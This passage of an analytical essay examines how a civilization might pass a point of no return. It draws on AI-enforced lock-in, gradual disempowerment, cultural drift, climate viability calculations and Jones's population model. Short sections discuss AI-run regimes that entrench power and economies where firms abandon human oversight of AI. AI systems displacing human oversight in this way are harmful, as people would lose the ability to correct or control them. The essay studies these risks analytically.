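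MacAskill argues that institutions could become permanently entrenched, even though hardly any has lasted for more than a small part of the human past. He says that past change doesn't imply future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel is spinning and then settles in one slot. The analogy illustrates his conclusion but adds no evidence for it, because a roulette ball is certain to lose energy, whereas he has to argue separately that the causes of social change will run out. He lists death, unreliable heirs, new inventions and foreign competition as causes, and explains how each could end.

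In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raises a deeper objection. As long as the oppressed reproduce with variation, selection favours any trait that helps them resist or evade control. Miller expects an arms race like the one between cheetahs and gazelles, and he argues that an AI-run regime couldn't permanently escape it unchanged. An AI with fixed values is static and brittle, so its subjects will eventually find a way around it, while one whose values can change may keep up with them but won't preserve the same regime.

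The first half of this dilemma confuses fixed goals with fixed methods. Cheetahs have wanted to eat gazelles for a very long time while getting better at catching them, and an AI with an unchanging goal could likewise keep improving its surveillance. The second half is true but may not matter, because humanity's potential could be lost under a long series of quite different tyrannies, as long as none of them gives way to something better.

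Commenters also doubted that the subjects would evolve freely, since a world government might engineer people to be docile or decide who has children. One commenter noted that multicellular bodies have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although many still die of cancer. Miller replied by asking why powerful rulers or machines would keep docile humans when they could automate whatever they used the humans for. If they had no use for people, the result might be extinction rather than lasting oppression.

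Distance could also break up a regime. A commenter in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a discussion of MacAskill's essay, argued that a culture spread over many star systems can't stay in close enough contact to stop its parts from diverging. If a thousand settlements each had an independent 1 percent chance of regaining their freedom, at least one almost certainly would. But settlers could take the enforcing AI with them. All the settlements would then run the same software, so they might all regain their freedom or none might. As with stored copies, the estimate depends mostly on how independent the failures are.

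### Losing the capacity to respond

A society can also become unable to recover without anyone intending it. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a feedback loop in which a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it. Its main example is a city where organized criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, so each success makes the next one easier. HIV is similar, since it destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

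The essay distinguishes three capacities that people can lose: reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (being able to do it) and coordination (acting together). The damage is usually broad, so it also leaves people exposed to other threats. For example, a polarized country may find it harder to deal with an epidemic unrelated to its politics.

According to the essay, the critical threshold "typically comes well before the actor is maximally disempowered", and people usually can't pinpoint it. Simple numbers make both claims plausible. Suppose that a crime syndicate with M members grows by 20 percent a year if left alone. The police can arrest 20 members a year, minus one for every ten members the syndicate has, because members bribe officers and frighten witnesses. The yearly change in membership is

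0.2M − (20 − 0.1M) = 0.3M − 20

The syndicate's net growth is zero at about 67 members. A smaller syndicate shrinks until it is gone, and a larger one grows until it reaches 200 members, at which point the police can't arrest anyone. At the 67-member threshold, the police still make about 13 arrests a year, two thirds of what they could make at full strength.

Nobody in the city would notice anything unusual at that point. A syndicate of 70 members gains only one member in the following year, but about 14 years later it will have beaten the police completely. If the police know only that the natural growth rate is between 18 and 22 percent, the threshold could be from 63 to 71 members, so a chief who knew the exact membership still couldn't say whether a syndicate of 68 was past the point of no return.

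This threshold also depends on outside help. If a neighbouring city lends enough officers for five more arrests a year, the threshold rises to 83 members, and the police can defeat a syndicate of 70 after all. The essay allows for this when it says that control may become impossible "without outside intervention".

The essay speculates that most existential risks work somewhat like this, but concedes that it has no tight argument for the claim. Its advice to find and contain problems early is sound wherever the loop exists, but not every decline has one. A slowly shrinking harvest, for example, may frighten people into cooperating, so that their response gets stronger as the threat grows.

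*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of GDP. Even the worst governments of the past depended on human workers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in most roles, rulers and companies lose much of their reason to look after people, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and media that might have restrained them. People might be getting richer the whole time, so they could fail to notice that they were losing influence.

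One reply is that people who own AI systems don't need to work. If the systems serve them faithfully, they can direct the economy as shareholders, and voters can redistribute the profits. Kulveit and colleagues agree that owners and recipients of benefits might stay prosperous for a time, but doubt that humans would keep their influence, because firms that insist on close human oversight would lose to firms that don't. The disagreement is largely about whether governments could make every firm keep that oversight. No government has had to do this across a whole economy, so there is little historical evidence.

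*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes sudden, decisive AI catastrophes from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost trust weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the fatal weakening might still happen at a definite time, years before the shock. Kasirzadeh's model depends on critical thresholds but doesn't include their values, which are left to other research, so the model doesn't show when the point of no return occurs.

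### When nobody wants to go back

In these cases, people want to recover but can't. Suppose instead that a civilization loses interest in open inquiry. Its universities teach social graces instead of science, and everyone is content. The old books are still in the library, so the citizens could revive science if they wanted to. Whether they have passed a point of no return depends on whether they will ever want to.

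The chance of recovery in a given century is the chance that people come to want the old way of life, multiplied by the chance that they then succeed in restoring it. If the first is 2 percent and the second is 50 percent, the recovery rate is 1 percent a century. With an extinction rate of 1 percent a century, the chance of eventual recovery is 50 percent. If the chance that people come to want the old way of life falls to 0.01 percent, the chance of eventual recovery falls to about 0.5 percent, even if every library stays open. Apathy alone probably can't keep the chance that low, because children disagree with their parents and some of them read old books, so something else has to prevent the wish from coming back.

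MacAskill thinks that rulers might one day change people's values by design. Rulers who could choose the preferences of the next generation would have no need for secret police, because their subjects would sincerely approve of them. People usually imagine a future dictatorship differently, with most citizens secretly hating the regime. Unlike Greaves's secret dictatorship, this one would have no resistance movement.

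Moral progress can look the same to the people whose values change. Hardly anyone today wants to bring back slavery, and a slaveholder from 1750 might have called its abolition a decline in values. If we count it as a loss whenever people stop wanting what their ancestors wanted, abolition was a loss, but if we never do, the designed subjects have lost nothing. We need some way to tell decline from progress.

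One way to assess a change in values is to judge the new values directly, which brings back the disputes about what makes a future good. Another is to ask how the change came about and whether people could still discover that it was a mistake. Abolitionists had to persuade people who were able to disagree, so their success is some evidence for their view. If people were designed to approve of their values, their approval is no evidence that those values are good, because they would have approved of anything their makers chose.

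People with very different values can apply this test, but it has a drawback, because a society that keeps every moral question open also leaves open whether slavery is acceptable. MacAskill notes that declining to lock in one's values might seem reckless to someone who fears a future fascist regime. He also worries that if moral progress depends on new generations who don't simply inherit their parents' views, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values might stop it. A compromise would be to entrench rules that protect people's ability to object, such as free speech, and leave other values open to change.

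### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks values are already declining, and that this can happen without anyone planning it. In *Our Big Oops*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver notices and corrects errors fast enough for its speed and the road's bends. Three hundred years ago, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures changed slowly. Famine, war and disease wiped out those that drifted into harmful habits, and neighbours soon replaced them. Today the world changes much faster, activists push for new norms, and one elite culture dominates almost everywhere. Because cultures rarely die out now, their errors are corrected mainly by differences in birth rates.

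Hanson expects some cultural drift to be random, but he also suspects that people are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and promiscuity and less work, religion and fertility. The drift he describes is therefore biased, and wouldn't eventually reverse itself as unbiased drift would. Selection between cultures used to make upward steps in the random walk more likely, but without it human nature makes downward steps more likely.

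He projects that world population and the economy will peak and then decline, and that innovation will slow to a stop. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on his views, puts the end of innovation 50 to 100 years away. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, whose numbers double about every twenty years, would then take over. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would take about two centuries to overtake a population of 8 billion that halves every fifty years.

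A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* doubts that these groups would stay the same as they grew. Some members might rediscover liberal values, split off and become the majority, which would recreate something like the present world. Hanson has noted that many young people leave such groups, and that only groups insular enough to keep their young people could go on growing.

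A reader of Overcoming Bias asked why people couldn't correct cultural errors deliberately, just as they use vaccines to fight disease rather than waiting for unhealthy cultures to die out. The same reader acknowledged that some problems might damage people's ability to understand and correct problems. If falling fertility slowed science, there would be fewer people to work out a response, and the decline would keep reducing people's ability to stop it. Hanson's claim that cultures are becoming maladapted is most plausible for fertility, which is measurable. He also counts heavy spending on education and medicine as maladaptive, but that is much harder to establish.

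Whether the rise of the Amish or the Haredim would count as a recovery depends on what people hoped to recover. Population would grow again, and perhaps technology too. Hanson calls this outcome a win compared with extinction but thinks it should worry anyone who values today's dominant culture, since these groups might keep little of it. He suggests encouraging new subcultures that inherit most of that culture and experiment with family life, in the hope that some will have more children. On the test of open correction, these groups' insularity matters more than their religion, because a community that holds together by keeping its young people away from outside ideas makes it harder for them to find out whether it is wrong.

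Hanson expects the heirs to grow rich, peaceful and uniform, and then to drift into decline too. Bostrom would class an endless cycle of this kind as permanent stagnation. But some later civilization might learn to correct its own drift. If the odds of that stay the same each time, no single fall is a point of no return, as with repeated collapses.

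## Calculating a point of no return: the climate example

Climate researchers have defined a point of no return precisely enough to give it a year. They ask how long people can wait before it is too late to keep global warming below some limit, which is a much narrower question than whether humanity will keep its potential. But people can miss such a limit through many small delays, much as a civilization can lose its prospects, and the calculation shows what one has to specify to date the loss.

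### States from which a system can stay safe

The mathematics comes from viability theory, which studies whether a system can stay within chosen limits. If a car is heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. The driver can still stop in time when the car is 30 metres from the edge but not when it is 20 metres away, even though the car is undamaged and the road ahead looks the same. The *viability kernel* is the set of starting states from which a system can stay within its limits. This car leaves the kernel 25 metres before the edge, or 100 metres before it if the car is going twice as fast.

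On an icy road, a driver can't be sure that the car will stop in time. To allow for such uncertainty, a *stochastic viability kernel* contains the starting states from which a system has more than a chosen probability of staying within its limits until a chosen date. To illustrate this, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, calculated such kernels for a very simple climate model with a limit of 293 kelvin (about 20°C) on the average surface temperature. If the world starts in 2030 at 288 kelvin with the equivalent of 400 parts per million of CO<sub>2</sub>, and greenhouse gases then grow moderately, it has more than a 90 percent chance of staying below the limit until 2200. If they grow faster, as in another scenario, none of the starting states the researchers tried has even a 50 percent chance.

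### The first year in which the strongest action fails

These kernels leave out the driver, because each scenario fixes the growth of greenhouse gases in advance. To calculate a point of no return, van Zalinge and colleagues add the actions that people could take:

1. Choose the acceptable region, such as warming of less than 2°C.
2. Choose how likely the climate must be to lie in that region, for instance 90 percent.
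3. Choose the scenario that the world follows until someone acts, and list the reductions that are possible after that, including the most extreme one.
4. Choose a horizon. One version of the definition allows the climate to be outside the region for a limited number of years. The other ignores everything before 2100 and requires only that the climate be inside the region in that year.
5. Go through the years in order, applying the most extreme reduction from each year onwards. The point of no return is the first year in which even this fails.

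The two versions can give different results. If warming exceeded 2°C from 2050 to 2095 and then fell back, the world would pass the test for 2100 but fail a test that allows only 20 years above the limit.

In the simple model, the point of no return depends heavily on the required probability and the number of years allowed outside the region. In the moderate scenario, with a required probability of 90 percent and 20 years allowed outside, it is 2088. Allowing no years outside moves it to 2071, and allowing 50 moves it to 2116. If the 20 years stay fixed, requiring 99 percent gives 2058, and requiring only 80 percent gives 2127, which leaves 69 more years to act.

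Viability kernels are too hard to compute for a detailed climate model because the number of possible states multiplies with every quantity the model tracks. Van Zalinge and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking only the average temperature. They take 200 runs of a larger model in which CO<sub>2</sub> suddenly doubles, measure how the temperature responds over time, and use that response to predict the temperature's average and spread under other scenarios. They then apply the version of the definition that depends only on the temperature in 2100, with a limit of 2°C.

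If people could set the amount of CO<sub>2</sub> in the air directly, the point of no return in the moderate scenario would be 2055. If they can only cut emissions, it is 2026, largely because CO<sub>2</sub> lingers in the air and keeps accumulating for a while after emissions begin to fall. The paper cautions against giving much weight to the exact years because its model is highly idealized. Still, the 29-year difference shows that an estimated date can be far off if it assumes control that nobody has.

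### How much time each choice buys

A year later, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) published a more realistic calculation in *The point of no return for climate action*. They fitted a fast statistical model to the results of several dozen large climate models, treating each result as equally likely. They found that a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100 required limiting emissions from 2015 onwards to 424 billion tonnes of carbon. For the same chance of staying below 1.5°C, the limit was 198 billion tonnes.

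A budget alone doesn't give a date, because emissions can't stop at once. If a policy starting in 2025 raises the share of renewable energy by 2 percentage points a year, total emissions from 2015 onwards come to 335 billion tonnes. If all emissions stopped in 2025, the total would be 109 billion. The difference of 226 billion tonnes corresponds to the car's stopping distance, and it falls to 74 billion if the share rises by 5 points a year.

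The table gives the resulting points of no return for a 67 percent chance of success. Carbon removal here means taking large amounts of CO<sub>2</sub> out of the air towards the end of the century.

| Policy | 1.5°C | 1.5°C with carbon removal | 2°C | 2°C with carbon removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (2 points a year) | 2018 | 2026 | 2035 | 2042 |
| Fast (5 points a year) | 2027 | 2036 | 2045 | 2052 |
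| Extreme (emissions stop at once) | 2034 | 2042 | 2051 | 2058 |

Even the moderate policy was ambitious, since the renewable share had risen by only about half a percentage point in the ten years to 2015. The point of no return also depends on the baseline for measuring warming. Using an eighteenth-century baseline instead of a late nineteenth-century one adds 0.13°C to the warming so far. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, this moves the point of no return for the moderate policy from 2022 to 2016.

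The date also depends on how much risk people accept. Under the moderate policy without carbon removal, the point of no return for keeping warming below 2°C is 2022 for a 95 percent chance of success, 2026 for 90 percent, 2035 for 67 percent and 2040 for 50 percent. The chance of success declines fairly smoothly over these years, with no abrupt change in the climate in 2035. That year is exact because someone chose 67 percent, just as a steady decline has an exact date once someone specifies how much loss counts as drastic.

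So it makes little sense to ask when the climate will pass its point of no return without specifying a goal, a set of actions, a tolerance for failure and a time horizon. Changing any one of them can move the date. The same must hold for a declining civilization, where people disagree about all four.

### Deadlines that have gone by

Some of the dates given in 2018 have already passed. By those figures, it is too late for the moderate policy to hold warming to 1.5°C in 2100 with 67 percent probability, even with carbon removal. It is also too late for that policy to keep warming below 2°C with 90 percent probability unless carbon removal is used.

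The world has not cut emissions on anything like that scale. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> from fossil fuels in 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. Part of the decrease is probably a short-lived response to the conflict in Iran, and clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline. As of January 2026, Global Carbon Project put the remaining budgets at 170 billion tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> for 1.5°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C, or about 4 and 25 years of current emissions. National Sustainability News' *Three years of carbon budget left* reports a lower estimate of 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C.

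The budget for 2°C is about 288 billion tonnes of carbon. Subtracting roughly 10 billion for each year since 2015 from Aengenheyster and colleagues' estimate of 424 billion would leave about 314 billion. The two estimates count emissions slightly differently, but the older one seems to have held up fairly well.

The prospects for 1.5°C are worse. Reisinger et al. (2025) find no historical precedent or modelled scenario in which emissions fall fast enough to stay within the remaining carbon budget. According to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), the lowest peak in warming in the updated scenarios is about 1.7°C, and the scenarios that return to 1.5°C by 2100 depend on substantial carbon removal.

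Nobody could have seen these deadlines pass from temperature readings. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts human-caused warming at 1.38°C, while the observed average fell from about 1.5°C in 2024 to 1.39°C in 2025. Because single years vary, scientists judge the 1.5°C limit by a 20-year average. Aengenheyster and colleagues conclude that people will probably recognize only in hindsight that they have crossed a limit, and should therefore be more cautious.

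In the more recent *Spaces of anthropogenic CO2 emissions compatible with climate boundaries*, Bossy, Ciais and colleagues (2025) calculate the latest year CO<sub>2</sub> emissions can peak without breaching limits on warming, ocean acidification, sea level rise and the melting of Arctic sea ice. For a safety level of 67 percent, that year is 2031 for limiting warming to 2°C and 2026 for meeting all four limits together. Both dates assume that people can remove up to 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, about as much as fossil fuels now emit. Without any removal, the safety level for the 2°C limit would be only 11 percent even if emissions peaked in 2025.

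The safety level can also overstate the chance that a policy chosen in advance will succeed. It is the share of 1,500 versions of the climate model in which *at least one* emissions path stays within the limits, and that path can differ from version to version. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. One door always wins, so the safety level in this sense is 100 percent, but a person who has to pick without knowing where the prize is has only an even chance. People who must choose a policy before they know how the climate will respond may therefore have less time than these dates suggest.

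### Crossing a threshold and coming back

"No return" in these calculations means only that people will miss a target set for a certain date. A world that is 2.1°C warmer in 2100 has missed the 2°C limit but could be back below it by 2150. The loss lasts if warming changes something that cooling doesn't restore.

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedback drives it into a different state. Suppose each unit of change causes g further units in the next period. After 20 periods, an initial disturbance shrinks to 12 percent of its original size if g is 0.9, but grows almost sevenfold if g is 1.1, even if its original cause is gone. The crime syndicate's tipping point is 67 members, beyond which it keeps growing.

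Many such systems also show hysteresis, like the island that couldn't regain its fishing nets after the epidemic. According to the Global Tipping Points Report (2023), if the Amazon rainforest turned into savannah, it would have no viable way to recover for several centuries, even if temperatures returned to their present level. Greenland's ice could regrow, but far more slowly than it is melting, and only if the world became cooler than it was before industrialization.

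But crossing the threshold doesn't always cause tipping, because a slow system may not have time to change before conditions improve. *A simple dynamical system for representing climate tipping points with hysteresis* (Huntingford, Ritchie and Clarke, 2026) describes such a system with five numbers. Two are the temperature at which the system tips during warming and the lower temperature at which it recovers during cooling. Two more give the system's size at those temperatures, and the last gives its inertia. When global warming in the model rises past the threshold and falls again, systems with enough inertia never tip fully.

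Ritchie and others had earlier found an inverse-square law for how far and how long a system can exceed its threshold. If a system can just survive an excess of 0.4°C for 50 years, it can survive 0.1°C for 100 years, but 1.6°C for only 25. Large ice sheets respond slowly, so they are more likely than coral reefs to survive a temporary excess.

The point of no return can therefore come long after the threshold. Suppose that an ice sheet and a reef both start to shrink when warming passes a certain level, and that each can grow back only while at least 70 percent of it remains. If the ice loses 0.1 percent of its original size a year and the reef loses 1 percent, the ice reaches its point of no return 300 years after the threshold and the reef after 30. Bringing warming back below that level within 30 years would save both. Similarly, *Tipping risks from overshooting 1.5°C can be minimized*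 (2024) describes a study of four linked parts of the climate system, which found a high risk of tipping under current policies even if warming later falls below 1.5°C, and a much lower risk if people reverse the warming quickly.

In the same way, a craft whose learners have fallen below Henrich's critical number can still recover if people train more apprentices while good teachers are alive.

### Which states still lead back to safety

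Some kinds of trouble leave a system with more options than others. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) therefore sort a system's states by where people can still steer it from there. They picture humanity in a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark regions. The sunny regions are acceptable conditions, the current is what happens if nobody intervenes, and rowing is deliberate action.

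| Region | What people there can do |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Stay in the sun for good without rowing |
| Glade | Reach a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | Stay in the sun by rowing, or reach a shelter by passing through the dark |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun only by rowing; no shelter is within reach |
| Eddy | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
| Abyss | Delay the permanent dark, but not avoid it |
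| Trench | Never reach the sun again |

The *upstream* consists of all states from which people can reach a shelter, including some in the dark. The *downstream* consists of states from which they can reach a backwater but no shelter. A system can move between the main regions in only one direction, from upstream to downstream and then to the eddies, the abysses and the trenches, though it may skip some of them. It can therefore pass up to four points of no return instead of one.

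The classification separates present conditions from prospects. Suppose a civilization has used up something irreplaceable in year 150, but its schools and harvests are still in good order. If a permanent collapse will follow whatever people do, the civilization is in the sunny part of an abyss. Foragers who could still rebuild after a collapse may be in the dark part of the upstream. Bostrom's endless cycle of collapse and recovery is an eddy.

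Leaving the upstream need not be an existential catastrophe. Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which people control nature in every detail and can never stop, because they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly. These people might flourish as long as they kept the machines running. The loss of potential would depend on how likely they were to fail at this.

The lake is the hardest case for governments. They can keep conditions acceptable through constant effort, or accept some bad decades to reach a state that stays acceptable without that effort. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to a carbon-free economy might pose this dilemma if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off. A declining civilization might face it too if repairing its soil meant smaller harvests for a generation.

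A follow-up paper, *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), restates the regions in terms of viability kernels so that a computer can classify states. This is practical for models with a few variables. In larger systems, the borders exist in principle but are very difficult to find.

### The dispute over tipping points

Some climate researchers would rather stop using the term "tipping points". Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that it covers very different things. Ice sheet loss is self-amplifying and irreversible, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. The summer loss of Arctic sea ice, once a leading example of a tipping point, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

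Kopp and colleagues' most interesting case is the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. One review put its threshold somewhere between 1.4 and 8.0°C of warming. More research might not narrow that range, because the circulation may not have a single threshold. In some climate models, it collapses in some runs but not in others with identical emissions. They conclude that no particular level of emissions or warming marks the point of collapse.

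This is a good argument against a *point*, but a stochastic viability kernel doesn't need one. Suppose the circulation collapses in 10 of 100 runs if warming peaks at 2°C and in 40 of 100 if it peaks at 3°C. Someone who accepts a 20 percent risk can still calculate when it becomes too late to stay within that limit, although the answer explicitly depends on the choice of 20 percent.

*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term "tipping point" but defines it more strictly. A tipping point requires a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold at which that feedback takes over, and a new state that persists. A change that lacks one of these may be important, but it isn't tipping. Abrams and colleagues also say that the threshold is usually a surface, meaning that it depends on several variables together. Whether the Amazon survives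 depends on temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and deforestation, so it can withstand less warming as people clear more trees. The stricter definition answers much of the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't make thresholds easier to find, and their dependence on several variables is another reason to distrust a single number.

Researchers still disagree about whether setting a deadline helps climate policy. Henk Dijkstra, who co-wrote both papers on the climate's point of no return, hoped that "having a deadline" would give politicians a sense of urgency, according to Utrecht University's *Deadline for climate action*. Kopp and colleagues expect tipping points to attract attention without leading to much action, and they worry that people will despair when a deadline passes, or stop trusting scientists if no disaster follows. They present these effects as hypotheses.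 In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual warming held similar beliefs about whether anyone could control climate change, which suggests the framing made little difference either way.

Kopp and colleagues are more convincing when they say that every fraction of a degree matters. The difference between 1.7 and 2.5°C is just as important after the deadline for 1.5°C as before it. Missing a deadline rules out one goal under one set of assumptions, and people who treat it as the end may give up on goals they could still reach.

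They also doubt that anyone can identify irreversible social changes except in retrospect. And people may not agree on which changes are losses. In December 2023, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach a tipping point with "irreversible consequences". Many climate activists would have welcomed such a tipping point.

### Actions that decline with the civilization

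Anyone calculating the same kind of date for a civilization would have no agreed counterpart to average temperature and no set of 200 simulated histories from which to estimate how it responds. Early-warning signals might reveal some thresholds without a full model, but they wouldn't show which actions could still reverse the civilization's decline.

A further difficulty is that a civilization's decline may weaken its ability to act, as the crime syndicate weakens the police, so the decline may become harder to stop the longer action is delayed. The climate calculations don't include this feedback, so in them the fast policy is just as feasible in 2045 as in 2025, however warm the world has become.

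To keep warming within 2°C without carbon removal, the fast policy must start before 2045 and the moderate one before 2035. Suppose that a world government can launch the fast policy until 2040 and is too weak for anything but the moderate one after that. Its point of no return is then 2040, because it has been too late for the moderate policy since 2035. An adviser who assumed in 2039 that the government would keep its present abilities would calculate that it had six years left instead of one.

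## Calculating a point of no return: the population example

In *The End of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) calculates a point of no return for a whole civilization. In his model, people have slightly too few children to replace themselves, so the population shrinks by half a percent a year while living standards rise ever more slowly. For about two and a half centuries, a better policy could still reverse the decline. After that, even the best policy leads to economic stagnation and a vanishing population. Unlike the climate calculations, the model includes the effect of the decline on policy. The longer the decline has lasted, the less people gain by reversing it.

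### Why fewer people mean slower growth

Two builders can't use the same brick, but any number of them can use the Pythagorean theorem. Economists call ideas *non-rival* for this reason. One person's idea can make everyone richer, so a larger population, which has more people to think of ideas, gets richer faster. Jones writes the yearly growth rate of knowledge as

growth rate = N<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

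where N is the population and A is the stock of knowledge. The exponent λ is below 1 if people duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Jones uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2. With these values, doubling the population raises the growth rate by 68 percent, and doubling the stock of knowledge cuts it to a quarter. Income per person rises in proportion to knowledge.

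A stable population never stops finding ideas, so its income rises without limit, though more and more slowly. If a population shrinks at a constant rate, its total future research effort is finite. At 0.5 percent a year, that total equals what a stable population would do in 267 years. If knowledge also grows by 2 percent in the first year, income can never exceed about 3.4 times its starting level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. A stable population of a hundred million would have no such limit, so the limit comes from the decline in population rather than its small size.

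### The threshold

Jones then lets parents decide how many children to have. Parents value their children but ignore the ideas those children will contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for all. For comparison, Jones imagines a *social planner* who takes those ideas into account and sets fertility to make a typical generation's family line as well off as possible.

The planner's choice depends on a single quantity, x = A<sup>β</sup>/N<sup>λ</sup>, which Jones loosely calls knowledge per person. It is the inverse of the growth rate of knowledge, so x = 50 means that knowledge grows by 2 percent a year and x = 100 means 1 percent. If the population grows at rate n, x grows at the rate β/x − λn. Multiplying by x gives its yearly change:

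ẋ = β − λnx

The first term always pushes x up, because knowledge accumulates. Population growth pushes x down, while population decline pushes it up further.

Under the planner's policy, the economy has three steady states.

| Steady state | Population growth | x | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding Cosmos | 1.16% a year | 230 | 0.43% a year |
| Middle | 0.26% a year | 1,020 | 0.10% a year |
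| Empty Planet | −0.5% a year | rises without limit | falls to zero |

The middle state is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge, and it separates the other two. If society adopts the best policy while x is below about 1,020, it moves towards the Expanding Cosmos, where population and income both grow forever. If it adopts the same policy after x passes that value, it ends up on the Empty Planet.

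A planner would accept this because raising children takes time, and the extra ideas have to be worth that time. In the Expanding Cosmos people spend 46 percent of their time raising children, compared with 12.5 percent when parents decide for themselves. A population 1 percent larger adds about 0.015 percentage points to growth when productivity grows by 2 percent a year, but less than 0.001 when productivity grows by 0.1 percent. As growth approaches zero, the planner loses any reason to want more children than parents do.

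### A dated example

Suppose that x starts at 50 and parents' choices keep the population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year. The yearly change in x is then 2 + 0.00375x, and after t years

x = 583.3e<sup>0.00375t</sup> − 533.3

| Year | x | Productivity growth | Population (start = 100) | Income per person (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2% | 100 | 1 |
| 22 | 100 | 1% | 90 | 1.4 |
| 125 | 400 | 0.25% | 53 | 2.2 |
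| 261 | 1,020 | 0.1% | 27 | 2.8 |

Nothing visible happens in year 261. People are richer than anyone before them, and growth is about 0.1 percent both the year before and the year after. If the population started at 8 billion, about 2.2 billion people are left, roughly as many as in the 1930s. A government that adopted the best policy in year 262 wouldn't see it fail at first either, because the population would grow and start to shrink again only when x reached about 1,600. Jones calculates that income per person could rise by only another 31 percent from then on.

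*Low Total Fertility in Simple Economic Systems* (2024) describes a similarly tempting decline in a simulated foraging economy. Wealth per head rises as the population falls, until the population is so small that chance fluctuations lead to extinction.

### Whether anything is lost in year 261

Climate researchers put the point of no return at the first year in which the strongest possible action fails. By that test, Jones's civilization doesn't pass one in year 261. If x has reached 1,100 and people decide to have enough children for the population to grow by 1.16 percent a year, x falls back below 1,020 after 11 years, and the best policy again leads to the Expanding Cosmos. A population of 8 billion that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year takes about 2,900 years to fall to 5,000, and for most of that time nothing physical prevents a recovery. In year 261, however, the planner stops considering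 a recovery worth the effort.

This judgment depends heavily on how much the planner cares about the distant future. Jones discounts future welfare by 1.11 percent a year, which matches the yearly risk of death for people with a life expectancy of 90. A benefit 261 years away then has about 5.5 percent of the weight of the same benefit today, and one 500 years away has 0.4 percent. If the discount rate were below about 0.98 percent, all else equal, the threshold would disappear and the planner would choose lasting growth from any starting point. Bostrom gives future lives full weight, so a planner who accepted his argument would always want to turn back.

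After the threshold, therefore, recovery is still possible but no longer optimal for the planner. If potential means what humanity could achieve by acting for the best, none is lost at year 261. If it means expected value, the loss depends on what later generations want. If they all share the planner's preferences, the chance of recovery is practically zero and the loss is real, as in a civilization whose citizens no longer care about science, although a single generation with different preferences could reverse it.

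Real preferences may be harder to change than this suggests. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) cite a warning by the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues about a "low fertility trap" once cultures and economies are organized around small families. Geruso and Spears add that decline might be a "one-way ratchet", because people tend to think that the right number of people is whatever they are used to. In that case the best anyone could hope for is to stabilize the population, and stabilizing it earlier would keep it larger. Jones's model includes neither mechanism. If they exist, they would make recovery less likely with every generation, and x = 1,020 would play no special role in that.

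### How much the date depends on the numbers

The date is also sensitive to how fast ideas get harder to find. The following figures change β and keep Jones's other values.

| β | Threshold for x | Year in which x reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,020 | 261 |
| 2.2 | 870 | 221 |
| 2.4 | 600 | 156 |
| 2.5 | none | never |

When β is just above 2.4, the Expanding Cosmos and the middle state merge and vanish. Stagnation is then the planner's best outcome even in year 0, so there is no point of no return. Nobody knows β precisely enough to rule this out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses the same equation for ideas, sets β at 2.4 and λ at 0.75, almost exactly where the point of no return disappears. But the evidence Jones relies on is also consistent with λ = 1 and β = 3, and with those values the Expanding Cosmos survives.

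Jones reports another case without a threshold. In the main calculation, a 1 percent rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor. If extra income loses value somewhat faster as people get richer, only the Empty Planet remains, unless ideas matter much more for growth than Jones assumes. Jones says the three steady states exist for a range of plausible values, which seems right, but the central case lies close to the edge of that range. The model shows that a slow decline can have a calculable threshold, but the year 261 deserves much less confidence, and Jones says the results are not a forecast.

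### Whether fertility will stay low

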